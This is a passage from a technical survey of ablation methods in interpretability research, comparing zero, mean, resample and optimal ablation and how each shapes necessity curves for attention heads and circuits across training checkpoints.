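The amount of spoofing depends on how much x and x′ differ. Li and Janson found that random resampling did relatively little damage in the Greater-Than task and much more in indirect object identification (IOI). In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. All the prompts share one template, so they differ only in the noun and the dates. In IOI, the prompt names two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other as the recipient. These prompts come from several templates, so two random ones may differ at almost every position. Li and Janson attribute the greater damage in IOI to mismatched tokens, which make the component output information about words that aren't in the sentence.

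Counterfactual resampling avoids most of this. The researcher takes the replacement from a run on x̃, the corrupted version of the prompt, which differs in one detail. Because the other tokens match, most of the inserted information is still correct. The method therefore tests whether the answer depends on how this component responds to that detail.

Counterfactuals can be neutral or opposite. A neutral one removes the information that the answer depends on. For Greater-Than, Li and Janson followed earlier work in changing the last two digits of the first year to 01, so that nearly any ending is valid. An opposite one calls for a different answer, as when "key" replaces "keys". This usually does more damage than a neutral edit because it inserts evidence for the wrong answer. The effect therefore reflects both how much the model loses without the component and how strongly the component can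 mislead it.

Counterfactual resampling also can't be used for some behaviours, because they have no suitable pairs. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city" shifts every later word by one position, and swapping the order of two directions changes the token at most positions. Another limitation is that the replacement still depends on x, because x̃ shares most of its words with x. Even if counterfactual resampling has no effect, the model may still need the component for information that x and x̃ have in common. Li and Janson call such a method partial ablation. In total ablation, which includes zero, mean, random resample and optimal ablation, the replacement is independent of x.

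### The same head under four ablations

The imagined head can now serve as a worked example at a single checkpoint. Let s be +1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular. The head writes a = 4 + 2s, and the model scores the two verbs so that

logit("are") − logit("is") = 3s + (a − 4)

The other components contribute 3 towards the right verb, and a bias of −4 cancels the head's constant. For a plural subject, the right answer's margin over the other verb is the expression above, and for a singular subject it is the same expression with the sign reversed. In both cases,

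margin = 3 + s(a − 4)

In the intact model, a − 4 equals 2s, so the margin is 3 + 2s² = 5 on every prompt. If we treat "is" and "are" as the only options, the log loss on a prompt is ln(1 + e^−margin).

| Ablation | Head's output | Margin, plural | Margin, singular | Average margin | Accuracy | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0.007 |
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 0.049 |
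| Random resample | 6 or 2 at random | 5 or 1 | 5 or 1 | 3 | 100% | 0.16 |
| Opposite counterfactual | 2 or 6, reversed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.31 |
| Zero | 0 | −1 | 7 | 3 | 50% | 0.66 |

Mean ablation removes the head's contribution to the choice of verb, so the margin comes only from the other components and is always 3. Under random resampling, the other prompt has the same grammatical number half the time, and the margin doesn't change. The other half of the time, the head pushes the output towards the wrong verb and the margin falls to 1. Resampling only from prompts with the opposite number makes the head push towards the wrong verb every time.

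Zero ablation is the only method here that causes errors. With a = 0, nothing cancels the bias of −4, which pushes every prompt towards "is". Singular prompts get a margin of 7, higher than in the intact model, while plural prompts drop to −1 and the model gets them wrong. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude from zero ablation that half of the model's performance depends on this head, and from any of the other methods that none of it does.

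Log loss increases by 0.04 under mean ablation, 0.15 under random resampling, 0.31 with the counterfactual and 0.65 under zero ablation, so the largest estimate is about fifteen times the smallest. The counterfactual has the largest effect on the average margin, lowering it by 4, while the other three methods each lower it by 2. Random resampling has a higher log loss than mean ablation despite the same average margin, because the loss rises more when the margin drops from 3 to 1 than it falls when the margin grows from 3 to 5.

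Each of these figures is valid, but each measures the effect of a different change to the head: removing its distinction between singular and plural, substituting its output from a random prompt, substituting its output from a prompt with the opposite grammatical number, or removing both that distinction and a constant that the rest of the model relies on. The N(c,t) defined at the start therefore has a definite value only once the researcher has specified the replacement, the reference set and the score. Comparing N between two studies that made different choices can be misleading, even when both studied the same head at the same checkpoint.

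Every row except the first also puts the model in a state it never normally reaches. The head never writes 0 or 4, and it writes 2 only on non-plural prompts. Li and Janson argue more generally that the values of a network's components almost determine one another, so changing one almost always creates a combination new to the network. They therefore consider it more useful to ask whether the replacement misleads later layers than whether it is "out of distribution", the usual name for this problem.

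### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson think one total ablation measures importance better than the others. They ask how well the model could have performed, at best, without the component. If two replacements both carry no information about x but one harms performance more, the extra harm can't be due to the missing information. A fair measure should therefore use the least harmful replacement.

Their method, optimal ablation, writes the constant

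c* = the value of c that minimises the average of L(model with a(x) replaced by c, intact model)

where L is a loss that compares the two models' predictions on the same input. There is no formula for c*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains the model. The model's own weights stay fixed.

No other total ablation can produce a smaller loss by this measure. Let g(c) be the average loss when the constant c replaces the component's output. Zero ablation gives g(0), and mean ablation gives g(m), where m is the mean output. Random resampling draws its value independently of x, so its loss is an average of g over those values, which can't be lower than the minimum of g. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual resampling, because its replacement value depends on x.

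In the worked example, the best constant is 4, so optimal and mean ablation coincide. They differ when later layers respond badly to the mean. Suppose a later layer passes on the other components' contribution of 3s in full only when a differs from 4 by at least 1, and not at all when a is exactly 4. The intact model always passes it on in full, since its head writes only 2 or 6. Mean ablation now gives a margin of 0 on every prompt and a log loss of 0.69. The best constant is now 3 or 5, which gives margins of 2 and 4 and a log loss of about 0.07. By the standard of optimal ablation, nearly all the damage from mean ablation was due to the choice of constant.

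Li and Janson tested this on IOI in the fully trained GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters), ablating each of its 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks separately. For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of that of random resampling and 33% of that of mean ablation. They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of what the older methods measure. Among the total ablation methods, optimal ablation also ranked components most similarly to counterfactual resampling. These results come from one task and one model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

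The method requires a new search for a constant for every component at every checkpoint, whereas zero ablation needs no preparation and mean ablation needs only an average. The constant is also fitted to a set of prompts, so the researcher should measure its effect on other prompts. If the search stops too early, the result will overstate the component's importance.

Li and Janson raise a more serious objection themselves, which is that the best constant might activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. The component would then look less important than it normally is. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. But other researchers have found backup heads in transformers, which makes this reply less reassuring.

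The choice of loss also affects whether a curve can show that removing a component improves the model. Li and Janson score the ablated model against the intact model's predictions. Any departure from those predictions counts as a loss, even one that corrects a mistake, so necessity can never be negative. Detecting an improvement requires scoring the ablated model against the right answers.

Optimal ablation is best understood as a lower limit on the harm from losing a component's information. If even the best constant causes a large loss, the model, as it currently operates, needs that information. But Li and Janson acknowledge that there may be no way to prove rigorously that one measure of importance is the correct one. They also deliberately exclude from theirs a dependence on m that some researchers will want to know about.

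### Whether later heads may change their attention

All of these methods specify what to write in place of the component's output. When the component is an attention head, the researcher also has to decide whether later heads may change where they attend in response. Ignoring some constants, a later head's output at position i is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ rⱼW

where rⱼ is the rescaled residual stream at position j, W is a fixed matrix, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j. Removing an earlier head changes r. That changes the information the later head copies, and it can also change A, which determines where the later head copies from.

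Olsson and colleagues describe two procedures, both of which use zero as the replacement. In a full ablation, they run the model with a head's output set to zero and let everything after it change, including the attention weights of later heads.

A pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs. The first run uses the intact model and saves every head's attention weights. The second sets the ablated head's output to zero and forces all the other heads to use the saved weights. Later heads then attend to the same positions as before, but what they copy from those positions no longer includes the ablated head's contribution.

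The difference is greatest for heads whose main function is to direct the attention of other heads. An induction head, for instance, needs a previous-token head's output to locate the position to copy from, so copying fails when the previous-token head is fully ablated. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head keeps its attention weights from the intact run and still attends to the correct position. The previous-token head may then seem unnecessary, although the induction head can't work without it.

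Pattern-preserving and full ablation give the same result for a head in the last layer, because there are no later heads whose attention could change. The induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models formed in the last layer, so the finding that they account for nearly all in-context learning would be the same under either procedure. But the main results show only pattern-preserving ablations, with the full ablations in an appendix, so they may understate how much the models depend on previous-token heads.

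One reason Olsson and colleagues froze the attention weights is that fixing A makes the formula above linear in r. In a model made only of attention layers, the logits are then a sum of contributions, one for each path through the heads, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation. A pattern-preserving ablation subtracts exactly the contributions from paths through the ablated head. MLP blocks are not linear, so the logits of an ordinary transformer don't divide up in this way, and the mathematical reason for freezing the attention weights is much weaker.

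Full ablation matches the definition of necessity better than pattern-preserving ablation, because it lets the rest of the model respond to the removal as it normally would. Running both can still show why a head matters. If full ablation destroys a behaviour but pattern-preserving ablation barely affects it, the head matters mainly because it determines where later heads attend. Freezing the attention weights can also put the model in unfamiliar states, because later heads then attend to positions they might not have selected without the ablated head's output. Researchers can freeze the weights with zero, mean or resample ablation, so a report of a head ablation should state which replacement value they used and whether they froze the weights.

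## How the choice of ablation changes the result along a training run

Zero and mean ablation often agree better on finished models than the worked example suggests, but this is weak evidence that they agree throughout training. Only zero ablation removes the component's average output, and the two methods can diverge because that average can change from one checkpoint to the next.

### How far zero and mean ablation agree on finished models

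Li and Subramani made the broadest comparison of zero and mean ablation, using five fully trained models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of six tasks, they ranked the components on every example with an automatic method and defined the task's circuit as the components in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They ablated each circuit as a group and measured the drop in accuracy on all six tasks, which gave 180 drops across the five models. The drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at r = 0.97 when the circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP blocks. For circuits of individual MLP neurons, r was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the ranking method.

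The largest gaps were in the neuron circuits of two Llama models with 3.2 billion parameters. Under one ranking method, these circuits had a necessity of 0.48 and 0.49 with zero ablation, but 0.39 and 0.36 with mean ablation. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, mean ablation gave slightly higher necessity on average (0.59 against 0.56 under the paper's other ranking method). Zero ablation removes more, but it need not give higher necessity, because the score is relative to a random control ablated in the same way. If zeroing harms the model whichever components are ablated, that harm cancels out.

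*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found similar results with the two methods. It removed the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The reported drop was 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure across four samples of the test questions (6.8 and 5.9).

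Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) found mean ablation less useful in *Thinking Sparks!*, their study of the heads that become active when further training turns a maths model into a reasoning model. In a pilot on one 1.5-billion-parameter model, they compared five of these heads with five that were active in the original model. Mean ablation of either group lowered the score on AMC, a set of competition maths problems, from about 60 to about 50. Because the method barely distinguished the groups, they used zero ablation for the main experiments. In those experiments, the AMC score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 when they zeroed the reasoning heads, to 53.0 when they zeroed the original model's heads, and to 0 when they zeroed heads from a trivia task.

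Mean ablation lowered the score by about 10 points in this pilot, more than zeroing the reasoning heads did in the main experiment, so it was not too gentle, but it failed to separate the groups. Zero ablation does separate them, but that does not make it more accurate, because the groups may differ in their average output as well as in the information they carry. The score of 0 after zeroing the trivia heads could reflect either difference. Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal".

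The ablation methods differed most in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, which tried to prune GPT-2 small to the components needed for one task. The procedure ablated each component in turn, from the last layer to the first, and removed it permanently if the model's predictions changed by less than a threshold. When the task was completing three-letter acronyms, zero ablation could shrink the model by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, a model 33% smaller than the original got every validation item right with only two attention heads left alongside the MLP blocks.

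### Why these comparisons came out differently

The pruning study removed far more components at once than the others, which widens the gap between zero ablation and mean ablation. Suppose a researcher ablates k components, each with an average output of length 1 and an input-dependent part of typical length 1. If the averages all point in the same direction, they add up to a vector of length k. If the input-dependent parts are independent, they partly cancel and add up to a length of about √k. With 100 components, mean ablation may therefore remove a varying part of length about 10, while zero ablation removes that part and a constant vector of length 100. This is an extreme case, because real averages won't all line up, but it shows how zero ablation can become destructive when a study prunes most of a model's heads.

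The reference sets also differed. Li and Subramani averaged over corrupted versions of the task's short prompts, separately for each token position, so the mean preserved much of what the prompts had in common. Park and colleagues worked with long, open-ended solutions. At the 500th token, one solution may be setting up an equation while another is checking its answer, and an average over both doesn't represent either. Park and colleagues say this is why they distrust the mean.

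Finally, the comparisons required different levels of precision. Li and Subramani's 180 drops came from many models and tasks, and two methods can correlate strongly across widely varying values even if they disagree by several points on each one. Park and colleagues needed to distinguish two groups of heads with similar effects, so a disagreement of a few points mattered more.

### Why a high correlation does not guarantee similar curves

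Even a perfect correlation at every checkpoint would leave room for the necessity curves to differ. Write Zᵢ(t) for the effect of zeroing component i at checkpoint t, and Mᵢ(t) for the effect of mean ablation. Suppose that

Zᵢ(t) = k(t) × Mᵢ(t)

where k(t) is the same positive number for every component at a given checkpoint, but changes during training. At each checkpoint, the methods then rank the components identically and correlate at r = 1. But if k rises from 1 to 3, a component with a constant effect of 10 points under mean ablation has an effect that grows from 10 to 30 points under zero ablation. One curve is flat and the other triples.

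Comparing the methods on the final model would not reveal this. The methods would agree on which components matter most at the end of training, but a study of onset compares the same component at different points in training.

### The same head at two checkpoints

The head from the previous section can illustrate how such a difference arises. As before, s is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. Let b be the head's average output, which the bias in the later part of the model exactly cancels:

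a = b + 2s

logit("are") − logit("is") = 3s + (a − b)

The head always contributes 2 towards the right verb and the other components always contribute 3, so the intact model has a margin of 5 on every prompt, whatever the value of b. Suppose b grows from 0.5 at an early checkpoint to 4 at a late one, and the bias changes with it. The late checkpoint is the model in the earlier example.

Zero ablation sets a to 0, which leaves a margin of 3 − b on plural prompts and 3 + b on singular ones. Mean ablation sets a to b, so the margin is 3 on both.

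| Average output b | Zero: margin, plural | Zero: margin, singular | Zero: accuracy | Zero: log loss | Mean: accuracy | Mean: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 100% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 100% | 0.16 | 100% | 0.05 |
| 3.5 | −0.5 | 6.5 | 50% | 0.49 | 100% | 0.05 |
| 4 | −1 | 7 | 50% | 0.66 | 100% | 0.05 |

At the early checkpoint, zero and mean ablation give almost the same results, so a researcher who compared them there might reasonably use only zero ablation, which is simpler. By the end of training, zeroing the head causes errors on half the prompts, although the head contributes no more information than before. Mean ablation shows no change, and random or counterfactual resampling wouldn't either, because all three leave b in place.

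The accuracy curve under zero ablation is also misleading because it would show a sharp onset even though the head's function has not changed. The average output can grow smoothly, but accuracy falls from 100% to 50% as soon as b passes 3.

The late model relies on the head's constant output, and zero ablation detects this dependence. But this does not mean the head has become more important for telling singular from plural.

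Averaging the margin over both kinds of prompt hides the change. The loss on plural prompts exactly offsets the gain on singular ones, so the average margin after zeroing is 3 at every checkpoint. The cancellation is exact only because the example is linear and has equal numbers of each kind of prompt. Plotting the two kinds separately is an easy way to notice when an ablation pushes the model towards one answer.

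### How attention sinks can change the average

An attention sink is a head that puts most of its attention on the first token, whatever the text says. As a head turns into a sink, more of its output becomes constant. If it gives the first token a share p of its attention, its output is

a(x) = p × v + (1 − p) × r(x)

where v is what the head copies from the first token and r(x) is the weighted average of what it copies from the other positions. The first position can't receive information from later ones, so v is the same on every prompt that begins with the same token.

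Suppose v is 5 and r(x) is +2 or −2, equally often. A head that ignores the first token outputs +2 or −2, with an average of 0. If p rises to 0.9, it outputs 4.7 or 4.3, with an average of 4.5. The part that depends on the input shrinks from 2 to 0.2, while the average squared change from zeroing the head grows from 4 to about 20. A necessity curve based on zero ablation could therefore rise while the head is losing its information about the prompt.

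Sinks become common during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* classified every head in three models at up to ten checkpoints each. In Pythia 1B, sinks made up 10.9% of heads after about 6 billion tokens, 46.1% after 80 billion and 57.8% at the end of training, after 300 billion. In OLMo 1B, the share jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens. No head in layers 6 to 12 (counting from 0) was a sink at the earlier checkpoint, but at least 12 of the 16 heads in each of those layers were sinks at the later one.

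The first two layers of all three models had no sinks at any checkpoint. Zero ablation could therefore become more disruptive during training for heads in the middle of a model, but stay about as disruptive for heads near the input. Differences between their necessity curves would then partly reflect which layers the heads are in.

These figures come from one training run per model, and they measure where the heads attend, not what they output. If a head copies almost nothing from the first token, v is near zero, so the head's average output stays small and zeroing it does little harm. This may be common, since in the same paper, zeroing a group of former induction heads that had become sinks barely changed accuracy on repeated sequences. The spread of sinks is a reason to measure how much average outputs change, but it doesn't show that they change much.

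### How growing activations can change the effect of zeroing

The overall size of the activations can also drift during training. If every term in the residual stream doubled, layer normalisation would cancel the change, and the blocks would receive the same input as before. The outputs of many components can therefore grow together without changing what the model does.

If one component's constant output grows faster than everything else during training, zeroing that component has a growing side effect, even though the component carries no information about the input. In the earlier example of two vectors at right angles, removing the component's vector of length 4 strengthened the other signal by a factor of 1.67. With a vector of length 1, the factor would be only 1.05.

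### Recomputing the mean at every checkpoint

Mean ablation avoids these problems only if the mean comes from the checkpoint under test. Let mₜ be the component's current average output, dₜ(x) the part that depends on the input, and m_old an average saved from another checkpoint. Writing m_old in place of the component's output changes it by

(m_old − mₜ) − dₜ(x)

The first term is an unintended shift, and the second is the information the ablation is supposed to remove. Zero ablation causes the same kind of shift, with m_old equal to 0.

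In the worked example, the average at the early checkpoint is 0.5. Using that value at the late checkpoint, where the average is 4, gives margins of −0.5 on plural prompts and 6.5 on singular ones, so half the answers are wrong, as with zero ablation.

Researchers may be more tempted to make the reverse mistake, because they often analyse the final model first and already have its averages. Using the final average of 4 to ablate the head at the early checkpoint gives margins of 6.5 and −0.5, so half the answers are again wrong. The errors disappear as training continues and the true average approaches 4. The head would seem required early in training and dispensable later, although its contribution never changed.

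Resampled outputs should also come from the checkpoint under test, but the reference prompts should stay the same across checkpoints so that any change in the mean comes from the model. Li and Subramani's procedure is a practical way to handle prompts of different lengths. They average at each position over the reference prompts long enough to reach it, and use a single pooled mean for any position beyond the longest reference prompt.

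Some interventions can use values from a different checkpoint. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that solved a task and imposed them on the same heads in the checkpoint before. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the earlier model's missing performance. An attention pattern is a set of weights over positions that add up to 1, so its scale is the same in both checkpoints, whereas a head's output vector has no fixed scale. The experiment also tested whether the later patterns were sufficient to produce the ability in the earlier model.

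Computing the means is cheap compared with the ablations themselves. A single pass of the intact model over the reference set gives every component's average output m and V, the average squared size of its input-dependent part. The ratio

|m|² / V

indicates how much larger a disturbance zero ablation causes. In the worked example, it rises from 0.06 to 4, and for the imagined sink it rises from 0 to about 500. Plotting this ratio under the necessity curve warns the reader when the two ablations may be drifting apart. A high ratio doesn't prove that zeroing misleads, because later layers may ignore the constant, but it identifies the checkpoints where a second ablation is most needed.

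### What researchers have compared across checkpoints

No published study seems to apply zero, mean and resample ablation to the same components across a series of checkpoints, though an appendix may contain such a comparison. The size of the drift in real necessity curves is therefore an open question.

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) compares full ablation with pattern-preserving ablation, in which later heads keep the attention weights from the intact model. It notes that the two give similar results and reports those from pattern-preserving ablation. Both methods set the head's output to zero, so their agreement doesn't show whether the choice of replacement value matters.

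Other studies that follow components through training have relied on zero ablation alone. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) zeroed groups of first-layer heads at training steps 800 and 4,000. At step 4,000, zeroing four selected heads cut accuracy on a test task from 84% to 15%. Zeroing four other heads in that layer barely changed accuracy on that task (85%), but raised it from 22% to 34% on a version of the task unlike the training data. The second group may have been adding information that interfered with the answer, or the constant part of its output may have been biasing the model. Mean ablation could help distinguish these explanations.

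A more important case is the circuit for IOI, the task of naming the recipient, in Li and Subramani's results from the training of OLMo-2-1B. The circuit's necessity was 50 to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage, but 9 to 13% after the anneals, the short final phases with different data. The paper's check with mean ablation covers the five finished models but not these checkpoints. Repeating it on the last main-stage checkpoint and the two anneals would be a small experiment. If the drop disappeared, it would have reflected a change in how the model tolerates zeros, not in its need for the circuit's information. If the drop remained, there would be a stronger case that the model had come to depend less on the circuit.

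### Choosing an ablation and reporting disagreement

For most necessity curves, the best default is mean ablation with a reference set matched to the task and a mean recomputed at every checkpoint. This tests whether the model needs the component's information about the current prompt, which is usually what researchers mean by "required for a behaviour". Zero ablation is the better main measure when the question is whether the model could do without the component altogether, as in pruning. It may also be the only practical choice when no sensible reference set exists, but the conclusion should then be limited to complete removal. Counterfactual resampling is the most direct test when the question concerns one detail of the prompt, such as whether the subject is plural.

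Whichever ablation method produces the main curve, researchers should also plot a curve from a second method. If running both at every checkpoint takes too much compute, they can run the second at an early checkpoint, before and after the apparent onset, and at the end of training. Any difference in shape between the two curves is informative.

| Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Most likely reading | What to check next |
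|---|---|---|---|
| Effect rises | Effect rises | The model increasingly needs the component's information | Whether the dates of onset agree |
| Effect rises | Effect stays flat | The model increasingly relies on the component's constant output | Whether \|m\|² / V rises at the same time |
| Effect stays flat | Effect rises | Later layers may respond badly to the mean, or the reference set may be a poor match | Resample or optimal ablation |
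| No effect | No effect | The model can do without the component at these checkpoints | Whether another component takes over |

If, for example, mean ablation puts the onset between steps 2,000 and 3,000 and zero ablation puts it between steps 8,000 and 9,000, a researcher should report both intervals rather than average the curves or publish only the one with the clearer transition. The researcher can claim a single date for the onset only if the two intervals overlap.

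Some disagreement between ablation methods will be noise from the choice of prompts. To estimate how much, the researcher can repeat the same ablation on a second set of prompts. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* did this for zero ablation of 144 heads, and the two rankings of the heads correlated at 0.974. A correlation of 0.80 between zero and mean ablation would indicate a real difference if repeat runs of each method correlated that closely, but would mean little if they correlated at only 0.80. The researcher should also report the raw effects alongside the correlations, since two methods can rank components identically even when one produces effects three times as large.

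Another group cannot repeat an ablation from the method's name alone. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses "random ablation" to mean replacing a head's output with that of a different, randomly chosen head, whereas random resampling uses the same head's output on a different prompt. A report should therefore state the replacement value, the reference prompts and, if the value is an average, whether it was computed separately for each position and which checkpoint supplied it.

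## Choosing the components and the controls

The shape of a necessity curve also depends on which components the researcher ablates. The set of components that together carry out a behaviour, its circuit, can change during training, so the choice of components can depend on which checkpoint the researcher uses to identify it. Removing almost anything from a network does some harm, so the drop in performance after an ablation means little unless the researcher compares it with the drop from removing other components of the same kind.

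### Three ways to follow a circuit through training

In backward tracking, the researcher finds the circuit in the final model and ablates the same components at every earlier checkpoint. In forward tracking, the researcher finds the circuit at formation, the first checkpoint where it is recognisable, and ablates those components at later checkpoints through the end of training. In reselection, the researcher searches for the circuit again at every checkpoint and ablates the components found there.

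These designs can give opposite results for the same model. In the invented example below, each entry is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from ablating a head or group. The drop for a group is the sum of the drops for its heads.

| Heads removed | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Backward tracking (A and C) | 20 | 30 | 40 |
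| Forward tracking (A and B) | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Reselection (every head worth at least 10 points) | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Backward tracking gives a rising curve, forward tracking gives a falling one, and reselection gives a flat one. Each curve is correct for the heads it covers, but a researcher who saw only the rising one might conclude that the model had come to depend more on its circuit, when head C had actually replaced head B.

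Backward tracking suits anyone who already has a circuit from a finished model. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) uses it to follow a previous-token head through 22 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 410M. The paper also found that this head could not be reliably identified from the weights before it formed, so the backward curve describes its history but does not show that it could have been picked out in advance.

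*Talking Heads* (2024) examines a Pythia head that marks which of two names the model should avoid. It takes part of that head's weights from the fully trained model and tests how well they separate the two names in earlier checkpoints. This test would miss the same information if an earlier checkpoint encoded it in a different direction.

Backward tracking misses heads that dropped out before the end of training, and forward tracking misses heads that joined late. Both kinds exist. In the three models of *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, only about a third of the heads that were induction heads at either formation or the end of training were induction heads at both. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in Pythia 160M that began copying the right name in the IOI task after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly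 stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Tracking backward from the final circuit would have missed this head.

Reselection finds both kinds of head, but neighbouring points on the curve may describe different heads. The selection rule can also fix the result in advance. Yao and colleagues reselected neurons at each checkpoint by taking the smallest top-ranked set that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for subject–verb agreement. Necessity can't fall below 50% under this rule, so they tracked the size of the set instead. In Pythia 1B it went from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000 and back to 41 at step 50,000. To check whether the neurons stayed the same, they compared the sets' members. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were already in the set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. The attention heads were less stable, and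 none of the eleven training runs had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end.

A fixed selection threshold must also be comparably strict at every checkpoint. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tested this in Pythia 1B by scoring heads on their attention to a randomly chosen position instead of the correct one. At five checkpoints, the 99th percentile of these control scores stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, far below the paper's threshold of 50. The highest control score ranged from 7 to 767, so a threshold based on the maximum would have varied widely across checkpoints.

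### Reporting a frozen set beside a reselected one

The best solution is to report results for both a frozen set and a reselected one. The frozen set should include every component selected at formation, at the end or at any of a few checkpoints in between, and the researcher should ablate each member separately at every checkpoint. In the invented example, the replacement is visible in the separate curves for A, B and C but not in the flat reselected curve.

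Researchers can summarise the change in membership with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Some of the apparent turnover will be noise, because a component close to the threshold may pass on one sample of prompts and fail on another. Repeating the search at the same checkpoint with new prompts measures this noise. If two such searches have a Jaccard index of 0.7, an index of 0.65 between neighbouring checkpoints is no evidence of turnover.

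Researchers can also track a role instead of particular heads. Tigges and colleagues identified the types of head that solve IOI in the final Pythia 160M, then measured how much of the performance each type accounted for at earlier checkpoints and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These shares stayed fairly stable and mostly above 50%, even as individual heads changed roles. They conclude that the algorithm persists even when different heads carry it out. However, they started measuring only once every type of head had appeared, so they would have missed an earlier algorithm that used other types.

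### What the search method leaves out

Many studies select heads by where they attend, which can miss components that a behaviour needs. In OLMoE, one head in layer 3 attends to earlier copies of the current token. It never looks like an induction head, because it doesn't attend to the token after the earlier copy. But zeroing it in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reduced accuracy on repeated sequences by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads from the same layer. Finding an earlier copy is one step of the induction mechanism, but the paper screened only for the final step.

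Automatic methods, which estimate each component's effect from gradients, can disagree about which components matter. Li and Subramani used two of them, EAP-IG and RelP, on the same tasks and models. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Switching methods partway through a training run would therefore make the model look as if it had undergone a major reorganisation.

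### Separate prompts for selection and testing

The earlier advice to select and test components on different prompts matters more as the number of candidates grows. Suppose none of a model's 144 heads matters for a task, and each measured effect contains random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest measured effect will still average about 2.6 points, but the same head's effect on new prompts will average zero.

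This error can distort a curve as well as a single result. If a researcher picks heads in the final model and measures them on the same prompts at every checkpoint, the inflation will be greatest at the final checkpoint and may look like a late rise in necessity. Reselecting heads at each checkpoint using the test prompts inflates every point, most of all where true effects are small compared with the noise. Using separate prompts for selection and testing removes this bias, but it doesn't show whether another training run would produce the same heads.

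### Groups and single components

Ablating one head shows whether the model can do without it while the others remain, and ablating a group shows whether it can do without all of them at once. The effect of ablating a group isn't generally the sum of the individual effects, because the effect of removing one head can depend on whether another is present, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out. If one head passes information to another, removing either might lower the score by 30 points, and removing both might still lower it by only 30. If two heads are redundant, removing either might have little effect while removing both has a large one, which is why researchers use joint ablation to look for redundant heads.

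*Spectral Probe-Circuits* shows how much the choice of group matters. Pythia 410M got only 3.7% of items right on the paper's copying test. A first group of six heads accounted for 43% of that accuracy, a second choice of heads for 77%, and a group of all eleven heads with strong induction scores for 100%. Removing one head alone halved the accuracy, although that head attended most strongly to the first token. A narrower search might have suggested that the model's copying depended much less on induction heads.

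A group curve works for claims about a whole circuit, but single-head curves are better for finding when each head began to matter. A flat group curve can't show that the members of the group stayed the same.

### What a random control has to match

A matched random control repeats the ablation on randomly chosen components outside the circuit. There should be as many of them as there are in the circuit, because removing more of a model usually does more harm, and they also have to match the circuit's mix of component types. In a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters, MLP blocks are about 4% of all components but up to 41% of the components in Li and Subramani's circuits. A circuit of 50 components could therefore contain 20 MLP blocks, while 50 components chosen regardless of type would contain about two.

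Layers matter when choosing a control because some are much more sensitive to ablation than others. Yao and colleagues found that ablating the first MLP block at the subject's position disrupted the model so broadly that they left it out of their circuit analysis. If early components are generally more sensitive, a control drawn from all layers will make a circuit in the late layers look less necessary than it is. Li and Subramani's controls match their circuits in the number and type of components but not in layer, and their circuits lie mostly in later layers.

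Exact matching isn't always possible. A layer has many heads but only one MLP block, so the control for an MLP block has to come from another layer, preferably a neighbouring one. If the circuit contains more than half of a model's MLP blocks, too few remain for a control of the same type.

Excluding components from the control can also unbalance it. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) excluded the 300 heads with the highest induction scores from its random control. This prevents the control from removing induction heads, but if those heads are concentrated in certain layers, it also shifts the control towards other layers. In a training study, it makes sense to exclude from the control every head selected at any checkpoint, since a head that looks irrelevant early may join the circuit later.

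*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* used four to eight random draws instead of one because a single control could move accuracy by several points, when the intact model scored only 4 to 5%. Even eight draws give only a rough comparison. If the circuit does more damage than all B draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or 0.11 for eight draws. For a frozen set, the researcher should use the same control sets at every checkpoint, so that any change in the control curve comes from the model. A reselected set needs new controls whenever its size or layers change.

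### Li and Subramani's measure of necessity

Li and Subramani build the control into their definition:

necessity = (accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

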